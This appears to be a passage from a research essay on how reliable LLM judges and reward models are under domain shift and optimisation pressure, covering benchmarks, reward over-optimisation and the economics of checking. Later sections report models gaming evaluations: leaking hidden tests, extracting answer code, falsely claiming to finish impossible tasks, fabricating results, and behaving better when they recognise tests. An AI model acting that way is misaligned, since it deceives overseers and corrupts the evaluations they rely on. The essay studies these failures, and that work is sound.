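Newer evaluators often write out their reasoning, and many do very well on general benchmarks. RewardBench, released in 2024, has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, and covers chat, safety and reasoning. Zhang and colleagues say that its data are outdated and that many models overfit it, so the models' scores overstate how well they judge answers outside the benchmark.

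*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether judges can recognise a correct answer when they can't rely on style. Tan and colleagues took questions with known answers from college-level exams, logic puzzles, mathematics competitions and programming contests, and had GPT-4o answer each one several times. They kept only the questions that it sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, so that each pair shown to a judge contains one correct and one incorrect answer by the same model, in much the same style. An automatic checker and a second language model both marked the answers. Tan and colleagues discarded those on which the two disagreed, because these had mostly failed the automatic check over formatting.

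This left 350 pairs: 154 on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on programming. Tan and colleagues showed each pair to a judge twice, with the order swapped, and counted contradictory verdicts as wrong. GPT-4o did only slightly better than guessing. The test probably puts GPT-4o at a slight disadvantage, because it consists of questions on which GPT-4o is unreliable, but other judges also did poorly. The review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports scores of 59% to 64% for the reward models.

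In *JudgePanel*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested twelve existing judges and their own on both benchmarks. They used a version of JudgeBench with 620 pairs, 270 of them written by Claude models (*Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process*, 2026). The table gives some of their results as percentages of correct verdicts.

| Judge | Trained to judge? | RewardBench | JudgeBench | Fall in points |
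|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 78.8 | 57.7 | 21 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | No | 84.5 | 63.1 | 21 |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | No | 89.9 | 67.1 | 23 |
| ArmoRM-8B | Yes | 88.4 | 55.8 | 33 |
| CompassJudger-2-7B | Yes | 89.2 | 63.4 | 26 |
| Skywork-Critic-70B | Yes | 90.5 | 65.8 | 25 |
| JudgePanel-14B | Yes | 91.3 | 74.5 | 17 |

The table shows that general chat models, which nobody trained as judges, also fall by more than 20 points, so much of the fall for judges trained on preferences must be due to the difficulty of JudgeBench rather than the change of domain. Comparing a trained judge with the model it was made from is a fairer way to measure transfer. Zhang and colleagues made CompassJudger-2-7B from Qwen2.5-7B. Their training added about 10 points on RewardBench and 6 on JudgeBench, so a little over half of the improvement carried over.

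Among good judges, the RewardBench score is a poor guide to how well a judge spots errors on JudgeBench. Across all twelve existing judges, the correlation between the two scores is about 0.58. Six of the twelve score between 88.4% and 90.5% on RewardBench but between 55.8% and 67.1% on JudgeBench. Chance is unlikely to explain a spread that wide, since each JudgeBench score is based on 620 pairs and has a margin of error of about 4 points.

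### Swapping the order

Qian and colleagues also recorded how often each judge kept its verdict when they swapped the order of the two answers. Skywork-Critic-70B did so for 93% of pairs in RewardBench and 79% in JudgeBench. For the other 21% of JudgeBench pairs, the verdict depended on which answer came first, which is unrelated to which answer is correct.

Swapping the order of two proposals to see whether a judge reverses its choice is one of the few checks a funder can run without knowing any right answers. If the judge reverses its choice on a fraction $f$ of pairs, it is wrong in one of the two orders on each of those pairs, so its average accuracy over both orders can't be above $1 - f/2$. A judge that reversed its choice on 40% of pairs could be at most 80% accurate. The check can't show that a judge is good, because a judge that always preferred the longer proposal would never reverse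 its choice.

Swapping the order of the answers also complicates comparisons between papers, because researchers don't always score it the same way. In Qian and colleagues' test, Skywork-Critic-70B got 65.8% of JudgeBench verdicts right, but it was right in both orders on only 54.7% of pairs. Zhang and colleagues report 50.7% for the same judge on JudgeBench and 93.3% on RewardBench, a fall of 43 points instead of 25. A stricter scoring rule might explain part of this difference but not all of it, because the two papers report similar scores for CompassJudger-2-7B, 63.1% and 63.4%, even though that judge was right in both orders on only 49.7% of pairs. The judge's instructions and the software that reads its verdict can also affect the score, so a difference of a few points between papers means very little.

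The models behind these judges are also rather old, so the scores may understate what the newest models can do. Qian and colleagues' own judge scores 74.5%, which shows that GPT-4o's poor performance on these questions in 2024 was not a fixed limit.

### Solving a problem and judging an answer to it

A judge may do better on such questions if it can work out the answers itself. *S2J* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared how well language models solve problems with how well they judge other models' solutions to the same problems. Models that were better at solving were also better at judging. When the prompt included the correct answer, so the models didn't need to solve the problem, all of them judged correctly about 95% of the time.

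But a model that can solve a problem doesn't always judge answers to it well. Sun and colleagues found that the models in their first comparison misjudged pairs of answers on between 14.9% and 35.2% of the problems they could solve. Qwen2.5-7B, tested on general knowledge, mathematics and graduate-level science, had an average rate of 37.3%. On the science questions its rate was 44.5%, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

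In one example of this, the problem states that the point (4, 7) lies on the graph of $y = 3f(2x) + 1$ and asks for the sum of the coordinates of a point that must lie on the graph of $y = f(x)$. Substituting gives $7 = 3f(8) + 1$, so $f(8) = 2$ and the coordinates of (8, 2) sum to 10. Qwen2.5-7B solved this correctly when asked to. When asked to compare two solutions, it criticised the one that gave 10 and praised the one that halved the 4 instead of doubling it, which gave the point (2, 2) and a sum of 4. As a judge, it described the solutions without working through the problem.

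Sun and colleagues tried to correct this by training the model to solve each problem before judging, with the reward split equally between its solution and its verdict. Training on 20,000 pairs reduced the share of solvable problems that the model misjudged from 37.3% to 21.1%. Rewarding only the verdict reduced it to 30.4%. Rewarding only the solution raised it to 44.5% and lowered accuracy on correctness questions from 56.7% to 53.4%, so a developer could improve a model's mathematics while making it worse at judging mathematics.

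The same experiments directly tested transfer from checkable to uncheckable material. Training the judge on mathematics alone raised its accuracy on correctness questions from 56.7% to 62.8% but lowered its agreement with human preferences from 60.4% to 54.7%. Adding questions from other subjects brought agreement back up to 59.8%. Agreement rose above its starting point only when Sun and colleagues added human preferences to the training data. It then reached 64.3%, and accuracy on correctness questions reached 65.5%.

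These results help explain why the chat judge succeeded on school mathematics, since it may be able to solve the problems itself. They are less reassuring about research proposals, which have no answer that a judge could work out in advance.

### Long answers that need outside facts

In *OPENREWARD*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested existing evaluators on long answers about topics where a judge needs information that it may not have. The topics were general knowledge from Wikipedia, scientific research and medicine. The answers averaged 601 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), compared with 93 in RewardBench.

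Existing evaluators scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. Skywork-Reward-27B averaged 49.5% over the three subjects, JudgeLRM-7B 49.9%, RM-R1-7B 54.2% and RRM-7B 54.3%. Hu and colleagues then trained their own evaluator on about 27,000 pairs of the same kind. This 7-billion-parameter model, which can look things up with external tools before it decides, averaged 91.3%. On two general benchmarks outside its training data, its accuracy was 79.4% and 77.7%, an average of 78.5%.

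A fall of 13 points is less alarming than the others, and Hu and colleagues report that their evaluator has the best average of the five they compared on these benchmarks. But the comparison depends on a low score for RM-R1-7B, one of the other four. Hu and colleagues report that it scored 68.3% on RewardBench, whereas Sun and colleagues report 85.2%, well above the 77.7% for Hu and colleagues' model.

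To make each pair, Hu and colleagues had a language model write a question about a document and then answer it twice, first with the document and then without it. They labelled the first answer as better, and nobody checked the individual pairs. This is reasonable, since a model that can consult a medical text should make fewer mistakes about it. But an evaluator trained on 27,000 such pairs might learn to recognise answers written from a document, perhaps by their level of detail, without learning to check the facts. It would then score well on new pairs made the same way.

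Some large general models scored far below the roughly 50% expected from guessing on the medical questions. DeepSeek-V3.1 agreed with the labels on 33% of them and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 36%, so both must have favoured something more common in the answers labelled worse. They may have rated confident answers written from memory above cautious ones based on a source. Another possible explanation is that the labels are often wrong. Doctors could settle this by reading a sample of the pairs.

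### How hard is this problem?

The evaluators in these studies had to choose the better of two answers. In *Toward Trustworthy Difficulty Assessments*, Tabib and Deedar (2025) instead asked GPT-4o to label 1,825 programming problems from the practice site LeetCode as easy, medium or hard. It matched the site's label for 37.75% of them, while choosing at random would match about a third. Of the 385 problems that the site calls hard, GPT-4o called 321 easy and only 21 hard.

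For comparison, Tabib and Deedar trained LightGBM, a conventional statistical program based on decision trees, on the site's labels, and it was right for 86% of problems. The comparison was far from equal, because LightGBM relied heavily on two facts that they withheld from GPT-4o: the maximum size of the input and the share of users' attempts that succeeded. The success rate is practically a measurement of difficulty. They also didn't let GPT-4o reason in writing before answering. The result shows that GPT-4o couldn't guess the difficulty from the text of a problem, but not how well it would have done with the same information.

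In a second experiment, which doesn't depend on that comparison, they had GPT-4o write 385 new problems that were meant to be hard and then label their difficulty. It called 384 of them medium. Since it had called most real hard problems easy, it was probably responding to some feature of how the problems were written. A funder who asks a judge whether a project is feasible is asking for a similar estimate, and she has no success rate to give the judge.

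### Old priorities in a new domain

An evaluator can also fail in a new domain because it gives the wrong weight to qualities that it judges correctly. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by showing 21 LLM judges 50,013 pairs of answers and asking which answer was better overall and which had more of each of 87 qualities, such as clarity, detail or correctness. When two judges disagreed about the overall winner, they still agreed on 85.9% of the comparisons of single qualities. This figure excludes two judges whose verdicts depended heavily on the order of the answers.

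They then kept each judge's judgments about the 87 qualities and used a simple statistical model to estimate, from known labels, how much each quality should count in each dataset. Average agreement with the labels on new pairs rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved. Part of the gain came from one benchmark where differences in style made the labels easy to predict. Without that benchmark, the average gain was 4.0 points.

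The qualities that distinguish better answers vary between datasets. In one preference dataset, people or models tended to prefer the wordier answer, while in another, based on correctness, the wordier answer tended to be worse. Rewarding length, as a judge might learn to do from the first dataset, would make its judgments worse on the second, even if it measured length perfectly.

However, the high average agreement hides weaker agreement on correctness and factual accuracy, where a funder would least want it. When judges disagreed about which answer was better overall, they still agreed 91.5% of the time about which was more harmful, but only 66.0% of the time about which had the more correct final answer and 64.2% about which was more factually accurate. Reweighting the criteria can't correct a judge's error about whether an answer is true.

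### What a trained model reveals about its evaluator

Some studies measure transfer indirectly, by training a model with an evaluator's scores and then testing the model. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small language model, Qwen3-4B. They rewarded some copies using a program that checks the final answer to a mathematics problem, and others using a reward model trained on human preferences, which had no access to correct answers. They then tested all the copies on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

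The model solved 71.6% of the problems without this training, 79.8% after training on mathematics with the checking program, and 78.8% after training on the same problems with the reward model. A model can learn from a reward that is often wrong, so the similar scores don't show that the reward model judges mathematics nearly as well as the checking program. Even if the reward model scored the correct solution higher only 70% of the time, training would still, on average, make correct solutions more common. On OlympiadBench, which is harder, training with the checking program raised the score from 38.7% to 41.3%, while training with the reward model raised it only to 38.8%.

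The most striking result tells us even less about the evaluator. A copy trained with the reward model on chat prompts alone solved 79.2% of MATH500. Here the reward model was scoring conversation, so the success on mathematics shows that the trained model's abilities transferred, and not that the reward model can judge mathematics. (Whether an evaluator stays accurate once a model is trained to please it is a separate question.)

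Yin and colleagues used LLM judges to measure conversation quality, so their results also provide a small test of the judges. After an adjustment for length, Qwen2-72B preferred the chat-trained copy's answers to a reference model's in 61.2% of comparisons. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a newer judge, preferred them in 21.9%. Both judges ranked that copy above two copies trained with checking programs. A developer could have used either judge to choose the best of the three copies, but the judges disagreed on whether that copy had overtaken the reference model.

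### Which shifts cost the most?

One way to compare these falls on a single scale is to measure how much of an evaluator's advantage over guessing disappears. Guessing scores 50%, so an evaluator that falls from 90% to 70% has lost half of its advantage. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, reports two further results for a reward model tested with translated prompts and with answers in which some words had been replaced at random.

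| Change | Evaluator | Before | After | Advantage lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts translated into other languages | Reward model in the survey | 72.3% | 70.3% | 9% |
| Some words in the answers replaced | Reward model in the survey | 72.3% | 65.7% | 30% |
| Long factual answers to general benchmarks | Hu and colleagues' model | 91.3% | 78.5% | 31% |
| General benchmark to hard correctness questions | Skywork-Critic-70B | 90.5% | 65.8% | 61% |
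| General benchmarks to long factual answers | RM-R1-7B | 70.5% | 54.2% | 80% |

The comparison is rough, because the tests differ in difficulty as well as subject, and the last row uses the disputed score for RM-R1-7B. (With Sun and colleagues' RewardBench figure alone, the loss would be 88%.) Still, the losses follow a plausible pattern. Translating a prompt changes the evaluator's task little, while the two largest losses came when the evaluator needed knowledge or reasoning that its earlier tests seldom required. Judging research proposals seems more like the tasks at the bottom of the table than those at the top.

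How well an evaluator performs outside its training domain also depends on how it produces its score. Instead of a separate reward model, some developers use the probabilities that a language model assigns to an answer as an implicit reward. The survey reports that such evaluators lose up to 7% in accuracy when the answers come from a different model, and do worse than ordinary reward models. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) compared the two types using six language models and answers paraphrased or translated into French and Spanish. It traced the weakness to the implicit type's greater reliance on superficial features of the wording.

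### Do written reasoning and size help?

Written reasoning seems to help most when the test is unlike the training. Qian and colleagues trained the same 14-billion-parameter model in several ways on human preferences between chat answers. Trained only on the labels, it scored 87.8% on RewardBench and 76.3% on RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge notices small errors of content. Adding ordinary written reasoning to the training examples improved these scores by 0.3 and 1.4 points. When the examples were discussions in which several models argued about the answers and revised their opinions, the improvements were 1.7 and 7.5 points, so RewardBench alone would have shown little of the benefit.

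*Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) compares two kinds of critic, or evaluator that predicts how well an attempted solution will turn out. One kind outputs a number directly, and the other reasons in writing first. On problems like those in training, the critic that reasons had a slightly smaller average squared error. On a much harder mathematics competition, its error was less than half as large as the other's. This suggests that the reasoning critic lost less accuracy on the harder problems, not that it was as accurate there as on familiar ones.

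The effect of size is less consistent. In Qian and colleagues' table, the 7-billion-parameter version of JudgeLRM scores higher than the 3-billion version on RewardBench (76.3% versus 64.1%) but lower on JudgeBench (55.8% versus 60.0%). Increasing the size of an untrained Qwen3 judge from 14 to 32 billion parameters added about two points on each of two benchmarks.

Averaging repeated ratings from the same judge improves accuracy slightly. When Kwok and colleagues tested this on computer tasks, accuracy rose from 74.7% with one evaluation to 77.4% with sixteen. Combining three criteria instead of using one raised it from about 76% to 78.3%. Averaging reduces the judge's random errors but not the errors it makes every time. Their method also picked the better of two robots' attempts at a task 87.4% of the time, so a general model can do well on material very different from chat.

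A few hundred labelled cases from the new domain can also help. With 200 to 500 of them, JudgePanel's accuracy on JudgeBench rose from 74.5% to 77.9%. Cao and colleagues' method used 256 labels from each dataset and improved all four judges they tried by 1.7 to 4.1 points, whereas conventional fine-tuning on the same labels made two of the four worse. These gains are modest, so a funder with 256 proposals that experts had already compared might benefit more from using them to measure the judge's accuracy, which she could do to within about 6 points.

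### Where the right answers came from

She would need those experts because all of these measurements required correct answers in the new domain. Tan and colleagues took theirs from exams and contests, Hu and colleagues from the way they made the pairs, and Tabib and Deedar from a website's labels. The domain-adaptation bound also contains a term that nobody can estimate without such answers.

Researchers choose to study evaluators on tasks that have an answer key, or for which one is easy to make, and developers can use the same keys to train their models. A judge's score on a benchmark like JudgeBench may therefore be partly due to training on mathematics and programming questions with checked answers. Nobody can train an evaluator on checked answers about which untried research projects will succeed, so the average evaluator's record on the new domains studied so far is probably somewhat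 better than its record would be on domains like that one.

*Beyond Better Ideas* comes closest to measuring how well AI judges evaluate proposals. It reports a correlation of 0.46 between the best AI judge's scores and a human panel's, and treats the panel's opinion as the right answer. If reviewers often misjudge which projects will succeed, a judge with that correlation could be either better or worse than the panel.

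## Does a good test record hold once systems are optimised against the evaluator?

The answers in most of those tests weren't written to score well with the evaluator. That changes once the evaluator's scores affect decisions. Suppose experts compare ten random pairs of last year's research proposals, the chat judge gets all ten right, and the funder adopts it. This year the applicants know about the judge, so each of them has a language model write 100 drafts, runs the judge on all of them, and submits the one with the highest score. These are still research proposals, but unlike the ones on which the experts tested the judge, they were selected for its high scores.

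Selecting or training outputs to score well with an evaluator shifts the distribution of cases towards those the evaluator misjudges. An output can score highly because it is good or because the evaluator overrates it, and choosing the highest-scoring output favours both.

### The best of 100 drafts

A simple model shows how large this effect can be. Suppose each draft's quality and the judge's error in scoring it are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score is their sum, so its standard deviation is $\sqrt2$. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.51, so the top score among 100 drafts averages $2.51 \times \sqrt2$, or about 3.55. Quality and error vary equally, so on average each contributes half of the top score, about 1.77.

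Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. When both variables are normal with mean zero,

$$E[\text{quality} \mid \text{score}=s] = s \times \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}$$

If the judge's errors had half the standard deviation, four fifths of a high score would be quality.

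The applicants' chosen drafts average 1.77, which is much better than a random draft but below the 2.51 they would average with a perfect judge. The judge's scores overstate the quality of these drafts by 1.77 on average, even though its errors on random drafts average zero.

The judge also compares drafts less accurately once they have been selected for high scores. It prefers the better of two random drafts 75% of the time, but only about 63% of the time when each draft is the top scorer from a separate batch of 100. This is because the top scorers have similar scores, while the quality of drafts with the same score varies as much as before. The judge itself has not changed, so a new test on random drafts would again give 75%.

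### Rare errors that dominate the selection

In this model, a longer search always improves the result, and the best of 10,000 drafts has an average quality of 2.72. This improvement depends on the normal distribution, in which very large errors hardly ever occur.

Suppose instead that one draft in 100 contains a phrase that adds 10 points to its score, whatever its quality. On random pairs, the judge's accuracy falls from 75% to 74.5%, a difference too small to detect in a test on 200 pairs. But a batch of 100 drafts has a 63% chance of including at least one with the phrase, and such a draft will almost always win. The winner's average quality falls from 1.77 to 0.77. An applicant who wrote only ten drafts would do better, averaging 0.99.

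The phrase adds a fixed amount, so a much longer search would recover some quality by choosing among the drafts that contain it. Heavy-tailed errors are worse, because larger errors become rare only slowly and a longer search keeps finding bigger ones. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines this problem in reinforcement learning, in which developers adjust a model to earn a higher reward and usually penalise it for moving far from its original behaviour. The paper proves that if the reward's errors have light tails, relaxing this penalty can produce a model of arbitrarily high real value, but if they have heavy tails, some models earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original.

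Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of some reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed error. They warn that future sources of reward may have heavy-tailed error, since heavy tails are common elsewhere. We can't tell from the chat judge's 200 comparisons which kind of error it has, because an error that occurs once in 10,000 cases would probably not appear among them.

### How over-optimisation was first measured

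Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of reward-model over-optimisation, in which pursuing a higher score makes the results worse. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Because human labels would have cost too much, they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard and trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on its preferences. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the outputs with the gold model.

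They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far the optimised model's outputs have moved from the original model's. If $\pi(y)$ and $\pi_0(y)$ are the probabilities that the two models give to output $y$, the divergence is

$$KL = \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

For choosing the best of $n$ outputs it is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 3.6 for $n=100$. Writing $d$ for $\sqrt{KL}$, Gao and colleagues found that the gold score changed by

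$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha-\beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

where RL is reinforcement learning and the constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method and the proxy. The first curve rises, peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, and returns to zero at twice that distance. If the peak were at $d=2$, for instance, the best choice would be the best of about 148 outputs, and the whole gain would be gone by the best of about 24 million. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it then made accurate predictions up to $n=60{,}000$.

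The proxy score kept rising after the gold score had begun to fall. Independent, normally distributed errors could not have caused that fall, since they would only make the gold score rise less than the proxy score. Gao and colleagues think it happened mainly because optimisation took the outputs outside the range the proxy was trained on. For example, a proxy might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

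In experiments by Gao and colleagues, larger proxy reward models and more training data reduced the damage from optimising against the proxy. A penalty on KL divergence did not improve the gold score reached at a given distance from the starting model. It acted much like stopping early, though they caution that this may depend on the settings. The gold standard was itself a reward model, so the results do not capture any difference between its labels and what people want. Gao and colleagues also did not expect their models to be capable of manipulating the proxy on purpose, and they warned that the results might not hold for models that were.

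### More recent measurements

Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on preferences. It used GPT-4's verdicts as the gold standard and found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much more optimisation a proxy can support if it has more training data. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters. They trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of its preferences, and selected the best of up to 8,192 answers. They also proved an upper limit on the gain in a simplified setting where quality is normally distributed:

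$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of quality, $K$ is the KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons in the training data, and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise this limit, and only more data can.

In the experiments, the peak gain grew very slowly, as a multiple of $\sqrt{\log M}$ plus a constant, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. If this pattern continued, repeating the improvement from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would take about 1.2 billion comparisons. A formula using $\log M$ fitted the smallest proxy almost as well, and would put the figure at 150 million. Aouad and colleagues found each peak by looking at the gold score, which a developer with only the proxy cannot do.

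A proxy reward model's score can't replace an independent measure of quality. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compared three reward models by using each to choose the best of up to 405 answers. The standard Bradley-Terry model scored its own choices higher than the other two scored theirs, but the gold model, used as the reference for quality, scored the Bradley-Terry model's choices lowest.

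Which outputs an evaluator scores wrongly can matter as much as the size of the errors. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calculates this exactly for an invented system with five possible outputs and an average true reward of 0.31. One proxy overrates two rare, bad outputs. Flexible optimisation against it raises the true reward to about 0.67 and then lowers it to 0.40, while a restricted method that can adjust only one parameter ends at 0.60. A second proxy's largest error is the same size but falls on an output that is already common, so a small change can reach it. Even the restricted method can then reduce the true reward to 0.04, with a proxy reward of 0.87.

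### What developers can do about it

One remedy is to collect new labels as the outputs change. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit by assuming that developers cover the distance $d$ in $k$ equal steps and train a new reward model before each one. If the constants stay the same, the total gain is

$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha-\beta\log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d(\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log k)$$

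The new labels therefore add $\beta d\log k$. They reduce the damage from moving outside the training range, but not the effect in the best-of-100 example, where part of every high score comes from ordinary errors.

Developers can also combine several reward models, since a phrase that wrongly raises the score from one may not raise the scores from the others. *Whether or Where?* (2026) notes that such ensembles reduce over-optimisation in some circumstances. They won't help with errors that all the models share. The paper also describes methods that select less greedily. One of them, Best-of-Tails, estimates how heavy the tail of the scores is and uses the estimate to set how cautiously it selects.

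Other researchers check the proxy during training. Every 50 steps, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) measures how often the proxy and the gold model agree about pairs of the current model's outputs. A developer needs this figure because it covers the outputs the proxy is now scoring. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) reports that frequent audits reduce the gap between proxy and gold reward, which it compares to economic rent, a form of unearned income. In real use, however, someone has to supply the gold verdicts. Yang and colleagues expect exploitation to become easier as rewards depend less on independent evidence.

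### Which successes should count?

A capable model can also look for flaws in the test while taking it. When a model gets a high score in a way the designers didn't intend, researchers call it reward hacking. This makes it uncertain how many of the successes in a track record are genuine.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had this problem in June when it was estimating the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same software. In one case the model put code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about hidden tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended heavily on how METR scored these attempts.

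| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

None of these rules is clearly right. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability. Counting it as a success measures something other than the ability to do the task. Discarding such attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. All three rules also count undetected cheating as success. METR did not consider any of the figures robust, and relied on other benchmark scores and the general trend to conclude that the model was not far beyond the state of the art.

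On the day METR published this, OpenAI announced a record score of 88.8 for the same model on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Buntz (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that OpenAI had acknowledged in its documentation that the model sometimes cheated on tasks and fabricated research results. Neither this admission nor the score alone shows whether the model cheated on Terminal-Bench.

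Impossible tasks make cheating particularly easy to detect, because any claim to have completed one must be false. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites two results from developers' own reports. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These figures measure different behaviours, so they can't be used to rank the models. Nor do they show how often the models cheat on ordinary tasks, where a model can often succeed honestly.

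Bowkis and colleagues, writing about AI systems that do safety research, point out that training on human approval leaves behind the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch. Suppose that 80 of a model's mistakes are obvious and 20 are subtle, and that reviewers catch 95% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones. If training eliminates exactly the 78 mistakes they catch, 4 obvious and 18 subtle ones remain. Equally careful reviewers will then see far fewer problems, but they will catch only about a quarter of the mistakes the model still makes.

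### Recognising a test

A model that can recognise a test may behave differently in it, much as drivers slow down when they see a speed camera. The speeds the camera records are poor evidence of how they drive on the rest of the road. A model can behave this way without planning to deceive anyone, because training may have rewarded careful work more on problems laid out like a benchmark than on other problems.

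*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) describes how OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, trained models to avoid covert actions. The rate of these actions fell sharply, but the models' written reasoning often showed awareness that they might be in an evaluation. When the researchers varied this awareness, the models took fewer covert actions if they believed they were being tested and more if they didn't. The researchers therefore couldn't rule out that recognising the tests explained part of the improvement.

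If a model can recognise tests, passing them is weaker evidence of how it will behave in use. Tests that a model recognises can't distinguish one that always behaves well from one that behaves well only when tested, just as more school mathematics couldn't distinguish hypothesis A from B. If a model passes 300 tests but recognised 270 of them, only the other 30 show how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of about 10% on its failure rate in that situation, instead of 1%. The tester usually doesn't know how many tests the model recognised.

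METR observed substantial awareness of being tested in GPT-5.6 Sol, including reasoning about the evaluation environment. It still found the model's visible misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had detected and reported it, and would probably have detected worse tendencies too. METR said it might worry more about a later model with far fewer visible faults, because that model could have learned to avoid detection. A cleaner record is therefore ambiguous unless the tester has some reason to think the model couldn't tell when it was being checked. METR thinks a traditional test before release can't establish this, because that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

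### Fresh, hidden and later checks

Testing can still be useful after optimisation. In the best-of-100 example, a second judge whose errors were independent of the first judge's would give the winning draft an average score of 1.77, which is its true average quality. Optimisation selected for the first judge's errors, which the second judge doesn't share, so the difference between their scores would show how much the first judge had overstated the draft's quality.

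In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, such as deception and caving to a user's mistaken beliefs. For each kind, the agents worked to improve scores on three to five benchmarks without seeing the test examples, and the researchers kept a further benchmark secret. For all ten kinds, the method that scored highest on the known benchmarks also beat the untrained model on the secret one. When the agents optimised a single benchmark instead, the improvement did not generalise.

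Chen and colleagues also used the secret benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so it was no longer a neutral test of the chosen methods. They therefore tested those methods again with Petri, a tool that runs simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, whose results they had not used for selection. The chosen methods did better than the untrained model in almost every comparison. Chen and colleagues also point out that the best score on the known benchmarks was the highest of about 150 attempts, so it is too high on average.

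Hidden tests can still look like tests, and a model may behave better when it recognises one. A retrospective check avoids this by using cases from ordinary use, selected only after the model has finished with them. The model can't single out those cases for better behaviour, because nobody has chosen them yet. If it behaves well on every case because any of them might be examined, the user has no reason to complain. The funder could have experts re-examine a random sample of this year's comparisons, including the proposals that lost. The sample would contain the optimised drafts that applicants submitted, and would show how often the judge was right about them, as far as the experts could tell.

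## How far should one rely on an evaluator whose verdicts can sometimes be checked?

Once the experts have re-examined their sample, the funder will know roughly how often the judge is wrong about this year's proposals. Whether that error rate is acceptable depends on what a mistake would cost her and what it would cost to catch one. These costs are easier to estimate in an ordinary business. Suppose a company's chatbot answers customers' questions about their bills, and an LLM judge passes or fails each answer before the company sends it. An employee can check an answer for $5, and a wrong answer that reaches a customer costs the company $200 on average.

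### When to skip the check

Let $p$ be the probability that an answer the judge passed is wrong, $L$ the loss if it is, and $c$ the cost of a check that would reveal the mistake. Sending the answer unchecked costs $pL$ on average, and checking it costs $c$. The company should therefore skip the check when

$$pL < c, \qquad\text{or}\qquad p < \frac{c}{L}$$

Here the threshold is 5/200, or 2.5%. By the rule of three, about 120 error-free checks would make the company 95% confident that the error rate is below this. The company has to draw those answers at random from the ones the judge passed for its own customers. If one of the 120 is wrong, the upper bound rises to about 3.9%, and the company would have to check about 190 answers in total, without finding another mistake, to bring it back down to 2.5%.

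This standard is cautious, because the rule needs only the company's best estimate of $p$. A company that began by treating every error rate as equally likely would estimate $p$ to be below 2.5% after 39 clean checks. The other 81 checks cost about $400, which is reasonable if the company is about to stop checking thousands of answers.

The threshold is lower when a wrong answer costs more. If a wrong answer cost the company $20,000, the threshold would be 0.025%, and the company would need about 12,000 clean checks, at a cost of $60,000. If an expert comparison costs the funder $1,000 and choosing the worse of two proposals wastes $10,000, her threshold is 10%, and she needs about 30 clean comparisons to show that the judge meets it. The ten clean comparisons that persuaded her to adopt the judge show only that its error rate is below about 26%.

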